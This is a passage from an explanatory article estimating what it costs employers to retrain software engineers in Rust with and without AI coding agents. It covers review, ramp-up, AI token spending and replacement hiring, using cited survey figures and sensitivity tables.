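The $200,000 includes overheads such as payroll taxes, health insurance and equipment. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, the median US software developer earned $135,980 in May 2025, and the top tenth earned more than $214,670. OfficeBlues, which republishes the Bureau's data, gives a mean of $148,100. The mean is more useful for a large workforce because multiplying it by the headcount gives total pay. Overheads of 35% would bring it to $200,000. Tunguz (2026), in *When AI Costs More Than the Engineer*, puts the full cost of a senior engineer at $224,000.

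### Three ways to make the change

If output rises evenly from 40% to 100%, the average shortfall is 30%. Over nine months, that costs 9 × 0.30 × $16,667, or $45,000. The ramp-up starts after the course, so the estimate doesn't count the course hours twice.

| | No AI | Delegation only | Delegation with learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Course fees | $3,000 | – | $3,000 |
| Course hours | $8,000 | – | $8,000 |
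| Slower work | $45,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Colleague's review | – | $7,500 | $7,500 |
| Practice without AI | – | – | $15,000 |
| Total per engineer | $56,000 | $12,500 | $38,500 |
| Total for 10,000 engineers | $560 million | $125 million | $385 million |

Delegation alone costs less than a quarter as much as learning Rust without AI. It expands the range of work the engineer can produce but may not improve her unaided skill. The estimate for learning without AI leaves out review, and would rise to $63,500 if it included the same help from a colleague.

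Delegation with learning may also produce less skill than the no-AI case. She spends 80 hours on the course and about 150 practising, compared with roughly 1,500 hours writing Rust by hand in the no-AI case. Researchers haven't tested whether the course and practice would make her equally good at Rust.

Review could be a bottleneck in a large company. If each of 10,000 engineers needs 5% of an expert's time, the company needs the equivalent of 500 full-time Rust experts for nine months. If it had to pay them one and a half times the assumed rate, delegation would cost another $37.5 million.

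The Bureau counts about 1.72 million US software developer jobs in 2025 and expects 10% more by 2035. If a tenth of today's developers changed languages in one year, employers would spend about $9.6 billion without AI or $2.1 billion with delegation alone. The tenth is a guess, and employers could also make more changes if each one cost less. If they made about four and a half times as many, their spending with delegation would also reach about $9.6 billion.

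### The ramp-up with an agent

The estimate for delegation assumes that an engineer goes from 80% to 100% of normal output in three months, which no study has measured. The 80% also depends on what counts as normal output. In the earlier invented example, a Rust task took the engineer 12 hours with an agent, while a Python task took her 10 hours by hand and 8 with an agent. Her output in Rust would therefore start at 83% of what she produced in Python by hand, but 67% of what she could produce in Python with the agent. The lower figure fits an employer whose engineers already use agents, and it raises the cost of slower work from $5,000 to about $8,300.

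The estimate may also assume too little review. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) covers an Atlassian survey in which the share of developers who reported saving at least ten hours a week with AI fell from 68% to 26% in a year. Engineering leaders reported spending more time than developers on managing and correcting AI output.

### When later repairs cancel the saving

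Delegation alone costs $26,000 less per engineer than delegation with learning. If an engineer's lack of Rust knowledge leads to more than $26,000 in later repairs, the employer would have saved money by paying for her to learn it. That total includes only repairs for faults that knowing Rust would have prevented. If the agent misunderstands a refund rule, for example, knowing Rust might not have helped.

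At $100 an hour, $26,000 pays for 260 hours of repairs, or about an hour and three quarters a week over three years. Rare but expensive faults could cost as much on average. If one engineer in 20 causes a $520,000 fault, the average cost is also $26,000 per engineer.

The security scan by Baumann and colleagues gives a rough idea of how many faults this might take. Commits written almost entirely by agents introduced 0.32 more faults per 1,000 lines than code people wrote with an agent. If an engineer who didn't know Rust added faults at that rate, 100,000 lines of delegated code would contain 32 extra faults. At about a day's work each, fixing them would use up the $26,000. The scan didn't measure how well people knew the language, though, so the true number could be much lower or higher.

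The delegation case also assumes that the colleague stops reviewing the engineer's code after nine months, even though the engineer may know little more Rust by then. Continuing the reviews would cost $833 a month. If an engineer who had learned Rust no longer needed them, their added cost would cancel out the $26,000 about 40 months after the change began.

An employer can choose different options for different engineers. If it paid for 1,000 of its 10,000 engineers to learn Rust and let the others delegate, the change would cost $151 million instead of $385 million. After nine months, each of those 1,000 could review the work of nine colleagues, which would take 45% of the reviewer's time at the assumed rate.

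### AI spending caused by the change

Spending on AI varies widely between companies. Jellyfish, which sells tools for tracking engineering work, found that at a typical company the median user's AI coding costs rose from about $5 to $81 a month in ten months. Anthropic says Claude Code costs large companies an average of about $13 per developer per active day, or $150 to $250 a month, with 90% of users below $30 a day. The daily average was $6 some months earlier (Rojas, 2026, *A coding assistant now bills $13 a day per programmer*).

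Some employers spend much more. iStart's *AI coding costs poised to overtake developer pay* describes a Gartner survey in which 23% of software engineering leaders reported token costs of $200 to $500 per developer per month, and 5% reported more than $2,000. (Suppliers charge for tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write.) Uber's costs reached $500 to $2,000 per engineer per month, according to TechStackups, and the company responded with a monthly cap of $1,500 for each tool. *AI Spending Cuts Hit Apple and Big Tech Engineers* (Blake, 2026) reports that Apple cut some engineers' allowances from $300 to $200 a day in October.

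The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day that month at list prices, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). At 21 working days a month, three months of this would cost about $151,000, 12 times the whole cost of delegation in the example. Very little of that belongs in an estimate of retraining costs, because these researchers would use agents heavily in any language, and OpenAI runs its own models, so it doesn't pay list price.

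The formula counts only the difference from what the employer would have spent anyway. If the payments engineer would have used $13 of AI a day in Python and uses $20 a day in Rust, the change costs $7 a day. If an employer buys its first agents for the move, everything it spends on them during the move counts. At $200 a month, that would be $1,800 over nine months.

An engineer who doesn't know Rust will probably use AI more at first, because she may give vaguer instructions, and Anthropic warns that vague requests make Claude Code scan a project broadly. Suppose her AI use rises by half for three months.

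| AI use before the change | Added cost over three months |
| --- | --- |
| $200 a month, about Anthropic's average | $300 |
| $200 a day, Apple's reduced allowance | $6,300 |
| $2,400 a day, OpenAI's median | $75,600 |

The cost of added AI use therefore hardly matters at an average company today, but it could become the largest cost for engineers who run many agents at once. ITPro reports that the price of a million tokens fell from more than $2 in June 2026 to 99 cents by 5 September. But Gartner (2026) predicts that AI coding costs will exceed the average developer's salary by 2028, because engineers will use many more tokens and model prices will rise. At OpenAI, researchers' use of coding agents has recently doubled about every month (Emberson, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*).

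### The inputs that matter most

Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones an employer should measure before it commits to a plan.

| Changed assumption | No AI | Delegation only | Delegation with learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $56,000 | $12,500 | $38,500 |
| Ramp-up without AI takes four months | $31,000 | $12,500 | $38,500 |
| With an agent, she starts at 60% and takes six months | $56,000 | $27,500 | $53,500 |
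| Review takes 20% of a colleague's time | $56,000 | $35,000 | $61,000 |
| AI use adds $6,300 | $56,000 | $18,800 | $44,800 |
| Pay and overheads are $224,000 | $62,400 | $14,000 | $42,800 |

Delegation alone remains the cheapest option in every row, not counting the cost of later repairs. Delegation with learning would become more expensive than learning without AI if an engineer could reach full output by hand in less than five and a half months, or if review took up much more of her colleagues' time. A company could test both conditions before moving everyone by giving a few engineers real Rust tasks and recording their output and their reviewers' hours each month.

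### Replacing engineers instead

The employer could also hire people who already know Rust, but estimates of the cost differ by a factor of 20. Dice's *Recruiting Devs Can Cost More Than $60k* (2016) quotes the Center for American Progress, a think tank, which put the cost of turnover at 10 to 30% of an employee's salary. A book extract in Fortune (2023) gives a range of half to two times annual salary. For a developer on the current median salary, that is about $13,600 at the lowest and $272,000 at the highest. Both estimates cover jobs of all kinds, not just software development.

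Vorobyov's *Replacing One Senior Engineer Costs $150K-$250K Over Three Years* gives a replacement cost specifically for software engineers, but the figure is an estimate by the software company Vorobyov runs. Vorobyov also cites a range of 90 to 200% of salary, from a 2008 guide for personnel managers.

The figures for recruitment alone are more precise but old. Dice reports that hiring a developer cost $22,562 if a company did its own recruiting and $31,970 if it used outside recruiters, when the average developer earned $94,083. At the same shares of today's median salary, those costs would be about $33,000 and $46,000. *8 Months*, by BlueOptima, which sells software for measuring developers' work, adds up to $13,400 in lost capacity over the eight months it takes to fully replace a developer.

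By these figures, replacing an engineer would cost an estimated $46,000 to $60,000, close to the $56,000 for retraining without AI. Delegation alone is much cheaper, but the new hire could write Rust without AI. If the employer needs that skill, the fairer comparison is with delegation and learning, which costs $38,500, about $7,500 to $21,000 less than a replacement.

The formula leaves out the cost of replacing engineers who leave rather than change languages, which some may do even if the employer plans to retrain everyone. If an extra 5% left and each replacement cost $53,000, the change would cost another $2,650 per engineer. If each replacement cost $200,000, the middle of Vorobyov's range, the added cost would instead be $10,000 per engineer, nearly as much as delegation itself. Agents could raise or lower the number of departures, since some engineers who would have struggled to learn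 Rust might stay, while others might leave because they don't want to spend their days directing an agent.
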